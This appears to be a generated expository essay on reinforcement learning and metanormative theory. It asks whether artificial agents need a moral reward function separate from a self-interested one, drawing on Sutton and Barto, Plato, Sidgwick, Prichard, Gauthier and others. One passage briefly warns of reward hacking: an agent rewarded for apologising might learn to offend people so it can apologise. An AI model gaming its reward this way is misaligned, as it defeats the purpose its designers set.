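# Separate Reward Functions for Morality and Self-Interest in Artificial Agents

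## Rewards, policies and two ways of judging an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. People have used it to make robots walk and to build a program that plays backgammon exceptionally well. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings a higher total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Designers write this rule themselves or have a computer learn it from data, so they choose the agent's goal.

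Usually the goal is a task, such as winning a game. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines behave towards people, have also begun to use reinforcement learning to make agents act morally. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, reconstruct the thinking behind this trend: moral good is one more goal a user can specify, so a reward function can express it, alone or mixed with the agent's other goals. They favour a separate function for morality because they take morality and self-interest to be distinct standards that sometimes conflict.

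### The agent and its environment

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard form of the reinforcement learning problem in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and the calculation of its reward.

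Their running example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) go back to its base and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability β and flattens it with probability 1 − β.

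A full table of such probabilities and rewards is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ that gives the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still makes a difference. This is easy to satisfy with a battery but takes more care with morality, where the past often matters. For example, a reward function can penalise a broken promise only if the state records that somebody made the promise.

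What the agent learns to maximise is a total over time, the return. Sutton and Barto write the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards weigh almost as much as near ones.

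One of the chapter's exercises shows that changing γ can change the best behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. An agent chooses between left and right every two steps. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0, while going right gives 0 and then 2. With γ = 0, left is better, by 1 to 0. With γ = 0.9, right is better, because always going right has a return of about 9.47 and always going left about 5.26. At γ = 0.5 the two tie.

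A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. "Always go right" is a simple example. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on. One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state, and an optimal policy is at least as good as all the others. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy, and all its optimal policies have the same value in every state.

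Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If that is true without exception, a single reward function could cover morality too. A separate moral reward might still help designers see what they were asking for, but it would not let them express anything that a single function could not. Sutton and Barto say the idea has proved flexible in practice, but they concede that the framework may not suit every decision problem.

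They also warn that the reward has to represent what the designers want, not a step towards it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. A moral reward carries the same risk, since an agent rewarded for apologising might learn to offend people so that it can apologise.

### Several rewards at once

In the textbook setting, rewards are "always single numbers". *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It defines a multi-objective Markov decision process, which keeps the same states, actions and probabilities but changes the reward function to return a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. The can-collecting robot might still receive 1 or 0 for a can, along with a second number that is −1 whenever it takes a drink that somebody has not finished. Taking an empty can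 would then yield (1, 0), and taking a colleague's half-full one would yield (1, −1).

The return also becomes a vector. One entry is the sum of the agent's rewards for cans and the other is the sum of its penalties for taking people's drinks, both discounted as before. The value of a policy is the pair of expected totals.

With this change, an optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to exist, at least in the sense given above. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a chapter of Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which one state has the value (1, 0.5) and another has (0.8, 2). The first state is better on the first objective and worse on the second, so arithmetic alone cannot rank them, but the agent still has to go to one or the other.

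One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, as *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) defines the term. For example, (1, 2) dominates (0.8, 2). A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the set of all such policies, called the Pareto front, shows the available trade-offs. Designers can safely discard any policy off the front. To choose among the rest, they need two things that Mertens and colleagues list: a utility function, which turns a vector into one number, and a decision about whether to apply it to each step's rewards, to the total of each run or to the average over many runs.

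The designer labels one entry of the vector moral and another selfish, and nothing in the mathematics determines these labels. Judging whether a label is apt requires an account of what morality is and how it differs from other standards, which researchers draw from philosophy.

### Normative domains and normative words

Suppose a man promises to drive his sick neighbour to the hospital on Saturday morning. On Friday night his employer offers him a well-paid shift that clashes with the drive, and he accepts. By then it is too late for her to find another lift. In most places the law doesn't require him to keep a casual promise like this, and if the money is worth more to him than her goodwill, taking the shift is the better choice for him. Most people would still say he acted wrongly.

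The three verdicts don't contradict each other, because each applies a different standard to the same act. Philosophers call these standards normative domains. Law and morality are two of them, and a third is self-interest, or prudence, which covers a person's own well-being, interests and flourishing. "Prudential" in this literature refers only to self-interest and doesn't imply caution. Knoks and Slavkovik report that the division into domains is the standard view in metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what all such standards have in common. In ordinary speech, people tend not to say which domain they mean. "He did the right thing" could be a legal, moral or prudential judgment, and a good deal of confusion about "moral" machines starts with sentences like this.

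Each domain also has different kinds of verdict. Knoks and Slavkovik sort the vocabulary into four main families, using the example of someone who must choose between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders.

Evaluative words include "good", "bad", "better" and "worse". The claim that giving the money is morally better than buying the ticket is evaluative. Things can be good or bad to different degrees, or neither good nor bad.

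Deontic words include "right", "wrong", "required", "permissible" and "forbidden". The claim that this person is morally required to give the money is deontic. It is stronger than the evaluative claim, since many people think giving can be better without being a duty. Deontic words do not come in degrees, so an action cannot be slightly required.

Fittingness words, such as "appropriate" and "justified", apply primarily to how a person responds to a situation, including why they act. Giving to charity because people are dying is a fitting response, but giving the same sum to look generous is not.

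The remaining family deals with reasons, the considerations that count for or against an act. The fact that people are dying, for example, is a reason to give. Reasons contribute to the final verdict within a domain, which a word like "right" expresses. They differ in strength, and a reason that is outweighed still counts. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with a stock case from philosophy, in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child is plainly right, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which helps explain why you would feel you owed your friend an apology.

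All four families apply in the prudential domain as well as the moral one. Taking the shift is prudentially better for the man with the sick neighbour, and the extra pay is a prudential reason to take it, but he is morally required to drive her.

### A game with two verdicts

Researchers who want to see morality and self-interest diverge in an agent's behaviour often use social dilemmas, games in which what is good for each player conflicts with what is good for both. In the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses the following payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell.

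| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives a higher reward in a single round whatever the other player does. Tennant and colleagues call the two motives for defecting greed (for the 4) and fear (of the 1). The other player has the same rewards, so two self-interested players both defect and get 2 each. Both would get 3 if they cooperated, so (3, 3) Pareto-dominates (2, 2).

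The best choice can change when the players meet repeatedly, as they do in the experiments of Tennant and colleagues, where one run lasts 10,000 rounds and the state each agent observes is the pair of moves from the previous round. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's last move. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always cooperates has a return of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a return of 4 + 18 = 22. For any γ above 0.5, always cooperating is an optimal policy against this opponent on the game payoffs alone. An agent that cooperates may therefore be following only its own interest.

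If the opponent instead cooperates no matter what, steady cooperation still returns 30, and steady defection returns 40. A self-interested agent would therefore take advantage of the other player in every round, leaving them with 1 each time. Many people would call that wrong, but nothing in the agent's own payoffs corresponds to their objection. Tennant and colleagues add a moral reward, which they keep separate from the game payoff and compute by a different rule. Can designers give morality its own reward function in this way, and if so, would that function capture how morality differs from self-interest?

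## Whether morality and self-interest can require different things

A separate standard for morality is worth having only if morality and self-interest sometimes require different things. They seem to for the man who took the well-paid shift instead of driving his sick neighbour, but philosophers have argued about such cases since Plato. Some would say he is mistaken about what is good for him, others that he has underrated the damage to his reputation, and a few that morality never requires people to do anything except look after themselves.

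### Four claims about independence

The statement that morality is independent of self-interest can mean at least four things:

1. The concepts differ. "Morally right" does not mean "best for the agent".
2. The verdicts sometimes conflict. An act can be best for the agent and morally wrong.
3. Moral truths do not derive from prudential ones. What makes an act right is not that it benefits the agent.
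4. The two standards share no scale. Nothing fixes how much moral importance outweighs a given amount of self-interest.

The independence claim is the claim that verdicts conflict, and it needs separating from the other three.

Almost everyone accepts that morality and self-interest are different concepts. People ask whether doing the right thing is good for them, and the question would be trivial if "right" meant "good for me". But different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. "The capital of Japan" and "the largest city in Japan" differ in meaning, but both refer to Tokyo. Similarly, someone who believes that God rewards every right act and punishes every wrong one can accept that the concepts differ and still deny that morality and self-interest ever require different things. They can also think that lying is wrong because it betrays someone's trust, whether or not God punishes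 it. On that view, doing the right thing is always in a person's interest, but moral truths do not derive from truths about self-interest.

Morality and prudence can conflict even if a common scale settles how they compare. Hurka (2010), in *Underivative Duty*, discusses a person who can produce either 9 units of pleasure for herself or 10 for other people. Suppose morality requires her to produce the larger total and prudence requires her to produce the most for herself, so the two conflict. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that in deciding what to do overall she should count her own pleasure one and a half times. Her 9 units become 13.5, which is more than 10, so she should keep them. If the alternative were 1,000 units for others, the same rule would require her to give hers up. Morality and prudence conflict in both choices, and one scale ranks the options in both. The example shows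 that this is possible because it is consistent, even if 1.5 is the wrong multiplier or no multiplier is right.

Anyone who denies that there is a scale therefore needs a further argument. Worsnip argues in *Eliminating Prudential Reasons* that if I can either give money to charity or spend it on a nice dinner, it is hard to see which reason is stronger, or even what could make one stronger. Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, are more hopeful about comparing reasons of different kinds. They point out that a dollar and a cent are both currency though one is worth far more, and that the feeling that two things are "just too different" to compare has often been wrong. Many people felt that way about water and chemical compounds until Lavoisier.

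### The ring of Gyges

The most famous argument that morality and self-interest conflict is in Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, one of Socrates' companions, argues against justice in the hope that Socrates will refute him. He reports the view that people naturally benefit from doing injustice but are harmed more by suffering it. Those who have experienced both, and can't do injustice without also suffering it, agree to give up both. On this view, justice is a compromise that people accept because they lack the power to do wrong safely.

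In *The Republic*, Glaucon then tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting inwards. The shepherd gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, nobody can imagine that the just man would keep acting justly.

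That last remark predicts how people behave, and the independence claim does not depend on it. Conflict requires only that the shepherd acted wrongly and was better off for it. A person who would throw the ring away can agree that using it would have made them better off. The ring matters because it removes punishment and disgrace, the usual reasons why crime leaves people worse off. Glaucon later goes further, imagining an unjust man whom everyone thinks just, and a just man who is thought unjust and tortured for it. If the just man still has the better life, justice itself must make it better, because he has nothing else left.

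Some real situations come close to having a magic ring. An executor may be the only living person who knows that a dead man promised money to a friend. If the executor keeps quiet and takes the money, no court or neighbour will ever find out.

### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, reached a conflict by a different route. He compared utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that brings the most happiness to everyone, with egoism, which tells each person to seek their own greatest happiness. His argument has five steps:

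1. It is reasonable for me to promote everyone's happiness. Sidgwick finds this as certain as an axiom of arithmetic.
2. It is unreasonable for me to sacrifice my own happiness to any other end.
3. Unless something guarantees that doing my duty also makes me as happy as possible, these two principles will sometimes call for different acts.
4. Neither experience nor moral intuition supplies that guarantee.
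5. So unless we assume the guarantee without proof, our judgements about what is reasonable contradict each other.

Utilitarians want to resist the second step. Sidgwick defends it by appealing to the difference between people. Each person is concerned with how their own life goes in a way that they are not concerned with how other people's lives go, and he does not see how anyone could prove that this makes no difference to what a person should ultimately aim at. A utilitarian might argue that the egoist's happiness is just one part of the universal good. The egoist can avoid this argument by claiming only that his happiness is the rational end for him, and not that it is part of the universal good.

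Sidgwick called the result a dualism of practical reason, which is our capacity to judge what it is reasonable to do. He did not conclude that people should give up morality. In most cases duty and interest agree, and reason supports both. In the rarer cases of conflict, he thought, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would no longer motivate us either way, so we would act on the stronger non-rational impulse. The first edition, which *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism* examines, ended more bleakly, with the "Cosmos of Duty" reduced to "a Chaos".

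This goes well beyond the independence claim, and Skorupski (2001), in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, cannot see how to state it coherently. If the utilitarian holds that only the general good gives anyone a reason to act, and the egoist holds that only the agent's own good does, their principles contradict each other however the world is arranged. Not even a God who rewarded virtue could reconcile them. If each holds only that their own kind of good gives some reason, both can be right, and there is no chaos to explain. Sidgwick needs principles that contradict each other only when duty and happiness conflict. Worsnip traces the problem to Sidgwick's treating utilitarianism and egoism as rival theories of everything one should do, whereas many philosophers now treat morality and prudence as two sources of reasons. Someone who takes the newer view can accept all the conflicts Sidgwick describes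 without concluding that they lead to chaos.

Skorupski gives an example of such a conflict. Fred and his fellow soldiers are holding a position against an evil enemy when a grenade lands among them. Fred's best chance of survival is to run, and his next best is to throw himself to the ground. If he falls on the grenade, he will die but save the most people. The soldiers have a duty to stay at their post, so running is best for Fred but wrong. Morality doesn't require him to fall on the grenade, though, and he may throw himself to the ground instead. A conflict between self-interest and duty is therefore not always the same as a conflict between self-interest and the greatest good of all, which can require more than duty does.

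### Rewards and punishments

Most of Sidgwick's utilitarian predecessors had tried to reconcile morality with self-interest by appealing to sanctions, the pleasures and pains that follow from keeping or breaking moral rules. Sidgwick examined these one by one and allowed that, in any tolerable society, people who do their duty towards others generally benefit from it, but nobody can prove from experience that they always do. Some crimes escape legal punishment, and these tend to escape public disapproval too, since Sidgwick noted that a secret crime escapes both. Party feeling can also weaken public disapproval during a violent revolution.

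Sidgwick concluded that in many cases most or all of a person's incentive to act morally would have to come from conscience, through the pleasures and pains of their own moral feelings. Some utilitarians hoped that sympathy would be enough, because a person who shares other people's joys and sorrows gains when they gain. Sidgwick agreed that sympathy makes up much of the inner reward of virtue, but denied that it makes each person's good coincide with everyone's. Sympathy varies a great deal between people and is usually strongest for those closest to us. The executor may feel a little guilt about a stranger and a great deal of pleasure at what the money does for his children.

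Sidgwick wrote that if God exists as theologians conceive of him, divine sanctions make it always in everyone's interest to promote the general happiness, so morality and self-interest never conflict. But he found no intuition that any such being would reward him for doing his duty. He found only a strong wish that one would, and he noted that a large proportion of human wishes go unfulfilled.

Even perfect sanctions would not remove the need for a moral standard. A God who rewards right acts must be able to tell which acts are right, and so must a person who hopes for the reward. A person would then have a prudential reason to do what morality requires, but only if they already knew what that was.

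### Prichard on duty and interest

Sidgwick worried that doing our duty might not be in our interest. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought this worry was misplaced, because even a proof that duty always serves our interest would not explain why we should do it. He argued this in "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" (1912) and more fully in "Duty and Interest" (1929). Hurka finds several arguments in Prichard's work, two of which bear directly on self-interest.

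A sceptic such as Glaucon assumes that we have reason to do something only when it serves our desires or interests. Keeping a promise often doesn't, so the sceptic concludes that we have no real duty to keep it. Prichard replied that we are more certain that we should keep our promises than we are of the sceptic's principle, so we should reject the principle. He thought we should treat Descartes' doubts about mathematics the same way. When we reflect on a piece of mathematics, we see that we know it, and that there must be something wrong with the theory that made us doubt it.

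Hurka imagines a man who wants above all to be rich, and whose most effective way of getting rich is to kill his cousin and inherit her money. The sceptic's principle implies that he ought to kill her, but most people will find it far more obvious that he ought not to. The example won't persuade someone who doesn't share that intuition, but Hurka replies that the sceptic's principle also rests on an intuition, and a weaker one.

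Prichard's other argument starts from the claim that whatever explains a duty also determines what the duty is. If I should keep my promise because keeping it benefits me, then my real duty is to benefit myself, and I keep promises only as a way of doing that. But we believe in a duty to keep promises, so the attempt to justify that duty replaces it with a different one. Hurka thinks the argument works without Prichard's strong assumption that the explanation determines the duty, because we can simply say that self-interest is the wrong explanation. I should relieve your pain because it is your pain, whether or not relieving it benefits me.

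The argument from explanation supports the claim that moral truths do not derive from prudential ones. It does not by itself show that the two conflict, since a duty with its own grounds might still always serve the agent's interest. Prichard sometimes added that, as a matter of fact, doing one's duty does not always serve one's interest. The examples of the executor's promise and the cousin's money make that hard to deny for anyone who measures self-interest by pleasure, money or the satisfaction of desire.

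### Justice as part of a good life

Plato would reject that measure, because on his view the shepherd lost something worth more than the kingdom he gained. Glaucon distinguishes things we want for their own sake from things we want for their effects, and asks Socrates to show that it is "without exception" better to be just than unjust. Socrates puts justice among the things we should want for both reasons. He argues that the soul has three parts (reason, spirit and appetite), and that a person is just when each part does its own work and reason rules. In an unjust person, the parts are in conflict. Socrates compares this to having a ruined body, when no amount of food, drink or money makes life worth living.

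If Plato is right, morality and self-interest never require different things. Critics have long objected that inner order differs from treating other people fairly. A calm, disciplined man whose reason governs his appetites might still decide to keep the dead man's money. Plato needs to show that such a man couldn't do this, but his comparison of justice to health doesn't rule it out.

Another objection is that acting rightly sometimes seems to require a real sacrifice, which would be impossible if the right act were always best for the agent. For example, it may be right for a soldier to give up his life in battle. On that view, this single brave act must be worth more to him than all the good things he could have done in the decades he gives up. Hurka, following the philosopher A. C. Ewing, finds this implausible.

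Hurka also applies Prichard's point about explanation to Aristotle, who on the usual reading held that we should act virtuously because virtue is part of a good life for us. Aristotle says that a good man may let his friend do a noble deed, because causing the friend to act can be nobler than acting himself. Hurka imagines two such friends beside a drowning person, each trying to let the other make the rescue so that he gets the larger share of nobility. Both overlook the reason anyone should rescue the person.

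A defender of Plato can answer that a good person doesn't think about his own good while he acts, even though acting well is in fact good for him. This removes the self-absorption but doesn't resolve the soldier's case. We would also still need an account of justice, because if justice is part of my good, I can't work out what is best for me until I know which acts are just. The moral standard would then be part of the prudential one.

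### Agreements between self-interested people

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes tried to show, without appealing to the soul, that acting justly is in a person's own interest. He considers a character called the Foole, who says that there is no such thing as justice and that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever this benefits the person who breaks it. Hobbes is thinking of agreements in which the other side has already done its part, or some power can force both sides to keep them.

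Hobbes makes two replies to the Foole. First, we should judge whether a choice was reasonable by what the person could foresee, so a cheat who happens to do well has still chosen badly. Second, people can't survive without allies to protect them, and no group that understood what the Foole was like would take him in or let him stay. He could get in only through other people's mistakes, and he cannot reasonably rely on those for his survival.

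This is good advice in many situations, but it depends on the odds. Suppose that a person would gain 10 by breaking an agreement and lose 1,000 if thrown out of the group. Breaking it is worth the risk only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 100, and the ring of Gyges reduces that chance to zero. Hobbes can say that nobody should trust their own estimate of such small chances. That supports keeping agreements as a rule, but it doesn't show that every breach is against the agent's interest. His reply also covers only people whose help or tolerance the agent needs, not those too weak to affect the agent's interests.

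David Gauthier used game theory to develop this line of thought in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever brings her the most in each situation. A constrained maximiser cooperates when she expects the other person to cooperate too, even though cheating would bring her more. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because people would offer her agreements they would not offer a cheat.

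Whether this pays depends on how well people recognise one another. Take the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier: 3 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, and 4 and 1 when one person exploits the other. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability *q*, and he exploits her. The expected payoffs are then

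$$\text{constrained: } 2 + rp - (1-r)q \qquad \text{straightforward: } 2 + 2rq$$

Constraint does better when

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}$$

When half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than cheats only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other (*p*) as to be exploited by a cheat (*q*). With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, they get 2.3 on average and the cheats get 2.2. If *q* rises to 0.4, they get 2.2 and the cheats get 2.4. When only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, *p* must be more than 11 times *q*.

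Gauthier held that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork, though not perfectly. This may well be true of neighbours and business partners, but it is less true of strangers. Somebody who could fake a cooperative disposition perfectly would do best of all, because they could cheat undetected, like the wearer of Gyges' ring. Gauthier also accepted that a morality built on mutual advantage leaves out animals and people who can offer nothing in return.

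Gauthier's theory helps show how one of the four claims can hold without the others. Suppose that the condition holds and that two constrained maximisers have recognised each other. Being disposed to cooperate benefits each of them, but one could still get 4 by cheating now, and she gets only 3 by cooperating. Gauthier replied that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. His critics answer that a useful disposition can lead to acts that are bad for the agent. On either view, she is following a rule that differs from "do what benefits you most now". Gauthier derives her moral rule from self-interest, but the two rules still require different acts in this case.

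### Egoism

Ethical egoism, the simplest denial that morality and self-interest can conflict, holds that the morally right act just is the one that best serves the agent's own interests. If it is true, the shepherd did nothing wrong, and a separate moral standard would duplicate the prudential one. The other denials do not make morality redundant in this way.

Two other views are also called egoism. Psychological egoism is the view that people only ever desire their own good. Even if that were true of people's motives, it would not follow that acting on them is right. Rational egoism is the view that people have most reason to do whatever serves their own interests. A rational egoist can agree that killing the cousin is morally wrong but hold that the murderer has no reason to care. Morality and self-interest can therefore still require different things on this view.

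The best defense of ethical egoism is that it is hard to refute on its own terms. An egoist is not making a special exception for himself, because he can say that everyone should put their own happiness first. Skorupski notes that this is why Kant's principle did not satisfy Sidgwick, who understood it to mean that whatever is right for me must be right for everyone in similar circumstances. An egoist can accept that principle. But consistency is not enough to justify egoism. Ethical egoism implies that a man who can safely kill his cousin for her money acts rightly in doing so, and few people are as sure of any argument for egoism as they are that this is false.

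### What the two standards share

The agent's own interests still count morally even if we reject egoism. Utilitarianism, for example, counts everyone's happiness equally, including the agent's. In Hurka's example, the agent's 9 units of pleasure make up the whole prudential sum, but in the moral sum 10 units for others outweigh them. If her own gain rose to 11, taking it would be right both morally and prudentially. The fact that she would enjoy something is a reason in both domains, and the verdicts can differ because morality also counts everyone else's happiness. Skorupski makes a related point about reasons of impartial good. If an act affects nobody else, the more good it does the agent, the more reason she has to do it.

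Worsnip asks what happens if we add prudential reasons to utilitarian ones. The agent's pleasure would count once because it is somebody's pleasure and again because it is hers. It would then be a mistake for her to treat herself as no more important than anyone else, which seems strange. One could avoid the double counting by saying that morality concerns only other people, prudence concerns only oneself, and the two have equal weight. In that case the overall verdict would be the same as the utilitarian one.

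Prichard and his Oxford colleague W. D. Ross held that we have a duty to promote other people's pleasure but not our own. Hurka, again following Ewing, points out that if duties are the only basic considerations, a person choosing between 1,000 units of pleasure for herself and 9 for others would have to choose the 9. Hurka calls this absurd and suggests making room for self-interest within morality by adding a permission, rather than a duty, to pursue one's own pleasure. This would allow her to choose 9 units for herself over 10 for others, but not over 1,000 for others.

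### One "ought" or several

Prichard and Ross could ignore prudential duties because they did not think there were any. Hurka, in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, finds the same assumption in a school of philosophers who taught at Oxford and Cambridge from the 1870s to the 1950s. They recognised only one "ought". They called it "moral", but did not use the word to distinguish it from a prudential "ought" or any other kind.

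Sidgwick counted egoism as a "method of ethics", a theory that competes with utilitarianism over what we ought to do, in the same sense of "ought". Prichard thought the prudential "ought" was not really an ought. In his view, when we tell someone he ought to save for his old age, we mean only that he will not get what he wants unless he saves, which is a factual claim about means and ends.

Hurka defends the single "ought" by arguing that without it, the conflict between morality and self-interest would disappear. If "you ought to keep the money" and "you ought to hand it over" used different senses of the word, two people who said them would not be disagreeing. A philosopher who believes in separate domains can reply that the statements still conflict, because nobody can do both. Whether some further "ought" settles which to do is a separate dispute.

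Worsnip denies less than the school did. He accepts moral reasons and reasons that come from a person's aims, but he rejects a third kind, which would require people to look after their own well-being whether or not they cared about it, and over and above its moral importance. His example is a father who walks for twenty minutes through wind and rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate. The walk leaves him slightly worse off overall, and no duty requires it. But he cares more about her pleasure than about staying dry, and he seems to be making no mistake. If the father had a prudential reason that he was not free to discount, it would have to count against the walk, and Worsnip sees no reason why the father's comfort should have that special status when his other projects do not.

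The hard case for Worsnip is someone who doesn't care about their own future. A 20-year-old who wants only pleasure now, and takes risks that may kill her, seems foolish whatever her aims are. Worsnip answers that she may be failing in a moral duty to her future self, who will want to see her grandchildren grow up and has no say in the decision. Many people will find it odd to call her immoral when "imprudent" seems to fit so well. This counts against his view, though perhaps not enough to reject it.

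Both versions are compatible with the independence claim as stated above, which says only that an act can be best for the agent and morally wrong. Prichard thought it a plain fact that some acts benefit the agent and others don't, and Worsnip says he does not deny it. On both views, the man who kills his cousin may end up better off, but this benefit is not in itself any reason for him to do it. If they are right, the prudential standard loses its authority, and we need the moral one as much as before.

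## Reading one reward function as self-interest and another as morality

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a numerical reward. The user chooses the goal, but textbooks often present it as the agent's own and describe the agent as maximising its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik take this description at face value, for the sake of illustration, and let the reward function stand for the agent's self-interest. This leaves open whether a program really has interests.

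### Normative words for a self-interested agent

They then look for parts of the system that words like "good" and "right" could describe, and choose an action taken in a particular state, a policy, and the reward signal.

An action in a given state is good for the agent if its reward is positive, bad if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. This judgement is local because it depends only on the next reward. Knoks and Slavkovik add a global judgement, under which even an action with a negative reward can be good for the agent if it is part of the optimal policy. For example, recharging brings the can-collecting robot no reward, but a robot that never recharges will soon need rescuing.

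The optimal policy also defines what is right. If an action is part of that policy, it is right for the agent, the agent ought to take it, and choosing it is a fitting response. When several policies are optimal, we can naturally extend this by calling an action permissible if it belongs to only some of them and required if it belongs to all of them. Whole policies can also be good, right or fitting, and we might call the best one the agent's most rational policy.

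In an earlier version of the paper, Knoks and Slavkovik judge how well an agent does by whether its behaviour actually maximises reward. They set aside the sense in which an action succeeds by helping the agent find a good policy later, as it can when an agent in training tries out actions partly to learn what they lead to.

Unlike rightness, reward comes in degrees, so a reward cannot be right or wrong. It can be an amount of goodness or badness, or the fact that an action has a negative reward can be a reason against taking it. Knoks and Slavkovik summarize the mapping in a table, paraphrased below.

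| | Deontic ("right") | Evaluative ("good") | Fittingness ("justified") | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a state, judged locally | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An action in a state, judged globally | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A reward signal | no | yes | no | yes |

The top row doesn't match their text, which explains "right" and "fitting" only by reference to the optimal policy. If "right" had its obvious local meaning, the right action would be the one with the highest immediate reward. Going left in Sutton and Barto's exercise with γ at 0.9 would then be locally right, because its reward comes immediately, even though no optimal policy includes it. Since "right" is supposed to express a final verdict, it seems better to follow the text and drop the deontic and fittingness entries from that row.

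Local goodness has its own problem because it depends on where the designer puts zero. Suppose we add 10 to every reward in a task that never ends. Every policy's value rises by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. But letting the battery run flat, which used to bring −3, now brings 7 and counts as good. Comparisons between rewards stay the same, since 7 is still less than the 11 the robot now gets for a can.

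The mapping also loses Knoks and Slavkovik's own distinction between a right act and a fitting response. That distinction depends on why the agent acts, and a policy doesn't represent motives. If "right" and "fitting" both mean "part of the optimal policy", they apply to exactly the same actions.

### A reward function for morality

A reward function, together with the instruction to maximise it, supplies a standard for judging the agent, and that standard plays the role of prudence. Morality is a normative domain with a similar structure, so a reward function can represent it too. Because the verdicts of prudence and morality can conflict (the independence claim), morality needs its own reward function. The same normative terms then apply to it, and the most moral policy is the one that maximises the moral reward.

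Knoks and Slavkovik call this the "most natural and conservative" way to represent morality, but they don't claim it is the only way. The independence of the two domains shows that one function can't serve as the standard for both, but not that a reward function can represent morality at all. Whether it can depends on the claim that the two domains have a similar structure, which most of the objections below dispute.

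Under the proposal, an agent behaves morally if its policy is morally good, right or fitting, which we judge using a moral reward function. On this view, we have no principled basis for calling an agent's behaviour moral without such a function.

### Finding a wallet

Suppose an agent finds a wallet in the street. It can return the wallet, leave it or keep it, with the following rewards.

| | Individual reward | Moral reward |
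|---|---|---|
| Return it | −1 | 2 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it | 5 | −4 |

Returning the wallet takes the agent a little time, and keeping it brings in some money. The task ends after this one choice, so the optimal policy under each function is to choose the act with the highest reward. The agent therefore ought prudentially to keep the wallet but morally to return it, and keeping it is morally the worst option. Leaving the wallet is neutral under both functions, but it is also wrong under both because it is never optimal.

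The two functions sometimes rank outcomes the same way. For example, an agent that finds five wallets, returns four and keeps one gets an individual reward of 1 and a moral reward of 4. If it left all five in the street, both rewards would be 0.

The two reward functions conflict because they rank the acts differently, not merely because they are different functions. Suppose we doubled the individual rewards to −2, 0 and 10 and called the result "moral reward". Keeping the wallet would still have the highest reward. In longer tasks too, multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the policies stay in the same order. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls two reward functions equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A moral reward equivalent to the individual reward would therefore have a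 different label but favor the same policies.

Even functions that rank policies differently may not conflict. Suppose the owner has told the agent that it can have the wallet, and the moral rewards are now 1 for returning it, 0 for leaving it and 3 for keeping it. Leaving the wallet ranks above returning it under self-interest and below returning it under morality, but keeping it ranks first under both, so the agent can do what is best by both standards.

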